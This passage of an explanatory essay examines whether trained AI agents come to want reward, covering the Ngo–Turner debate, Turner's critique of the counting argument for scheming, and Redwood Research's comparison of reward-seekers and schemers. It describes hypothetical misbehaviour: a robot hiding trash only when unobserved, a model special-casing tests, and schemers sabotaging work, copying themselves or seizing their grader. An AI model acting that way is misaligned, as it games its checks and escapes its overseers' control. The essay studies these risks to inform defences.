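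Ngo agreed that the real aim is an agent with good motives, but thought the advice was misleading in practice because developers have few ways to influence an agent's motives, and improving the reward function step by step is a very good one. Turner answered that he didn't know how a reward function shapes an agent's thinking, so he had relatively little idea how to improve one in a way that improved the other. He gave the example of *amplification*, in which AI systems help people judge an agent's work, and asked how anyone would know that this improves the agent, even if it improves the judgments.

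Ngo replied that nobody needs to know the whole relationship. He argued that rewarding agents for lying tends to make them less honest, and that amplification can help developers catch more lies. Turner accepted the common-sense advice not to reward obviously bad behaviour, and doubted only the more ambitious claim that an amplified reward is better in general.

Suppose the trash robot can tidy honestly, which earns a reward of 1 in 70% of sessions, or push the trash under the rug, which always earns 1. The person then starts looking under the rug in a quarter of sessions, and gives a reward of −1 for any trash there. The average rewards are:

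| What the robot does | Nobody checks the rug | The person checks a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always tidies honestly | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Always uses the rug | 1 | 0.5 |
| Uses the rug only when the person won't check | 1 | 0.925 |

The checks work as Ngo would expect, because honest tidying now earns more reward than always hiding trash under the rug. But if the robot can tell when the person is going to check, it earns the most reward by hiding trash only when the person won't check. Which policy the robot learns depends on what it can notice and what it tries, as Turner would expect. Byrnes has a similar worry about language models and their successors. A post quoted in *Reward Function Design* argues that a reward function will miss sufficiently sneaky misbehaviour, so an AI will come to feel that such behaviour is good.

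The GPT-4o-mini experiment also supports Turner's answer, since the model learned to special-case tests from training on honest solutions, where better grading couldn't have helped. But Ngo's working hypothesis is still a sensible default. If a developer catches the robot using the rug and does nothing about it, thinking harder about the robot's motives won't make it more honest. Developers can follow both pieces of advice by improving the reward and then testing what the model has learned from it.

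### The 2024 essay and its critics

In March 2024 Turner used the claim in a broader attack on arguments for existential risk from AI, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. He called Bostrom's account of reinforcement learning "nonsense". He objected that Bostrom had rejected reinforcement learning as unpromising, though it turned out to be one of the best available tools for aligning AI, since the training that made GPT-4 useful relied on it. He also blamed the idea of the reward maximizer for the thousands of hours he had spent proving theorems about power-seeking.

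A commenter thought this was unfair to Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, reinforcement learning meant a system that acts on its own in the world and receives reward from what happens there, whereas people trained GPT-4 partly by rating its answers. Pope replied that the basic mathematics was the same. The REINFORCE algorithm dates from 1992, 22 years before Bostrom's book, and already used reward to scale its updates. But *When is reward ever the optimization target* uses Branwen's objection about networks that learn to follow reward to argue that Turner's claim can't support some of his wider conclusions. Another commenter warned that people who think of training as merely making good actions more likely may wrongly assume that it can never produce a capable optimizer.

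The memo's main target was the counting argument for scheming, which doesn't depend on the claim about reward. According to this argument, training will probably produce a schemer because a schemer could have so many different goals. Turner drew a comparison with an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million problems in four-digit addition, which have 19,999 possible answers. A function chosen at random from all those that get the 992 problems right would answer only about one in 20,000 of the other problems correctly. If counting functions predicted what training finds, the network should have failed on new problems, but it learned to add.

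This is a strong objection to counting functions, but one commenter said that the people best known for counting arguments don't endorse that version. Hubinger said he had meant to count the settings of a network's parameters, or the programs that could produce a behaviour. Turner agreed that counting parameter settings made more sense, but reported that Hubinger also accepted that nobody understands those settings well enough to make the argument work. Turner concluded that scheming looks much less probable without the counting argument. How much less depends on how far a person's estimate relied on it. He left aside a separate argument that schemers' goals might be simpler for a network to represent.

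The memo also had a narrower scope than its title. Turner said he wasn't arguing that alignment is easy, and he excluded training that deliberately makes an AI agentic and autonomous. He found it implausible that developers would get a schemer just by scaling up networks, pretraining them and adding light training on human feedback. He still worried about people building agents out of language models and giving them large projects, about misuse by governments, and about the concentration of power. He supported testing for scheming and taking decisive action if anyone observed an AI seeking power on its own, but opposed laws that treat this as probable.

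*Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a later discussion, includes a reply that the worry was always about systems that pursue goals and use a language model as a component, not about a language model by itself. Turner's exclusions already allow for much of this. They also limit how reassuring the memo is about models like o3, whose developers used reinforcement learning to train their capabilities.

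### Arguing for danger from the opposite premise

Yudkowsky had already denied in "AGI Ruin" that training gives an AI the goal it was trained on. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made this denial central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", covers why an AI "trained to be helpful" would want the wrong things and what would be bad about AIs having strange preferences, according to *Resources for Chapter 4* on the book's website. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI if they build it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

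Soares explained the reasoning on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Our ancestors enjoyed sweet and fatty food, which led them to eat healthily. Now that we have Oreos and Doritos, the same enjoyment leads us to eat badly. Soares described this as a small difference in training that became a big one after a "technological upgrade", and he expects the helpfulness of today's AIs to break down in a similar way.

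Turner used evolution to argue that an agent needn't want reward, while Soares uses it to argue that an AI's goals may be far from what its developers wanted. Both can be right, because an agent that doesn't want reward might want to help people, tidy rooms or fill the world with something useless.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* objects that training a model for a particular task is less like natural selection than like selective breeding, the comparison Ringer had used. The breeding analogy supports the premise of the book's chapter better than its conclusion. Dogs don't want to meet their breeders' standards, but many of them behave much as their breeders hoped. However, Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned about an AI intelligent enough to escape its developers' control, and no dog has ever become intelligent enough to escape its breeder's.

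*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* starts from the opposite premise, that any capable agent will pursue high reward in training to protect its long-term goal. It argues that training therefore can't favour one such goal over another, so the goal will be random. The last step doesn't follow, because the outcome can depend on which motive was more common at the start, as in Geodesic's simulations. Pretraining or earlier fine-tuning can influence which motive that is.

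In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that an AI with alien motives might still be reliable enough in practice, even in situations unlike its training. He is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such motives to stop an AI smarter than people from seizing power.

### Reward-seekers and agents with other goals

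Whether Turner's claim is good news depends on what agents want if they don't want reward. Let $q$ be the probability that a powerful agent wants reward, $d_R$ the probability of disaster if it does, and $d_O$ the probability of disaster if it wants something else. The overall probability of disaster is

$$q\,d_R+(1-q)\,d_O.$$

Suppose Turner persuades somebody to lower their probability that training produces a reward-seeker from 60% to 10%, and they put the risk from a reward-seeker at 30%. If they put the average risk from an agent with some other goal at 20%, their overall risk estimate falls from 26% to 21%. If they put it at 40%, their estimate rises from 34% to 39%. These numbers are invented, but in general, making reward-seekers less likely lowers the estimate only if reward-seekers are more dangerous than the average agent with some other goal.

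Many unintended goals are fairly harmless. A robot with a habit of pushing things under rugs will annoy its owner, but it won't plan to take over the house. The most dangerous alternative is a schemer with a long-term goal that requires power. It differs from an agent that wants reward only for the current episode mainly in what it does when people stop watching:

| Situation | Wants high reward for this episode | Wants power in the long term |
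|---|---|---|
| Developers check its work | Does whatever the grader rewards, including flattery and shortcuts that the grader misses | Does much the same, so that developers will trust and deploy it |
| Nobody can check its work properly | Makes the work look good if someone will score it, and otherwise has no reason to do it well | May sabotage the work or copy itself to another computer |
| It could take over its grader | Does so if this brings more reward before the episode ends | Does so if this helps it gain power or prevents changes to its goal |

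Redwood Research considers reward-seekers and other fitness-seekers safer than schemers in many ways. Copies of a schemer may all work towards the same future, but a reward-seeking copy cares only about the reward for its own actions. It gains nothing if another copy escapes, so developers could reward it for reporting the attempt. Many fitness-seekers would also be satisfied with something developers could easily provide.

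In the AIXI example, seizing the button was worthwhile only with more than 50 steps left, so a robot that cares only about reward within a shorter episode would keep cleaning. Giving the robot full reward at every step would remove the incentive to seize the button in longer episodes too, provided the robot trusted the person to continue. A schemer given the same rewards would still want power.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that when AIs do safety research that people can't verify, developers should satisfy in advance any AI preferences that take few resources to satisfy. In such work, developers no longer control whether the AI gets what it wants, because it may be able to get it without cooperating. An AI whose preferences are already satisfied can stop worrying about reward and concentrate on the research, if it is inclined to. It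 has no reason to cheat once it has all the reward it wants, but it also needs some other motive to do good work.

These advantages shrink as the AI becomes more capable. An agent that can seize its grader in one step at almost no risk will do so even for a very small gain in a short episode, and it may then have to stop people from taking the grader back. Redwood Research expects wildly superhuman fitness-seekers to pose an enormous risk of loss of control, so developers will eventually have to avoid building them. For now, it considers fitness-seekers more likely than schemers and easier to defend against, which makes work on those defences especially useful.

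Developers would need different defences for the two kinds of agent, but they would find it hard to tell which kind they have. The July 2026 measurements of o3 don't show which kind it is, because either agent in the table would side with its grader while it believed people were checking its work.
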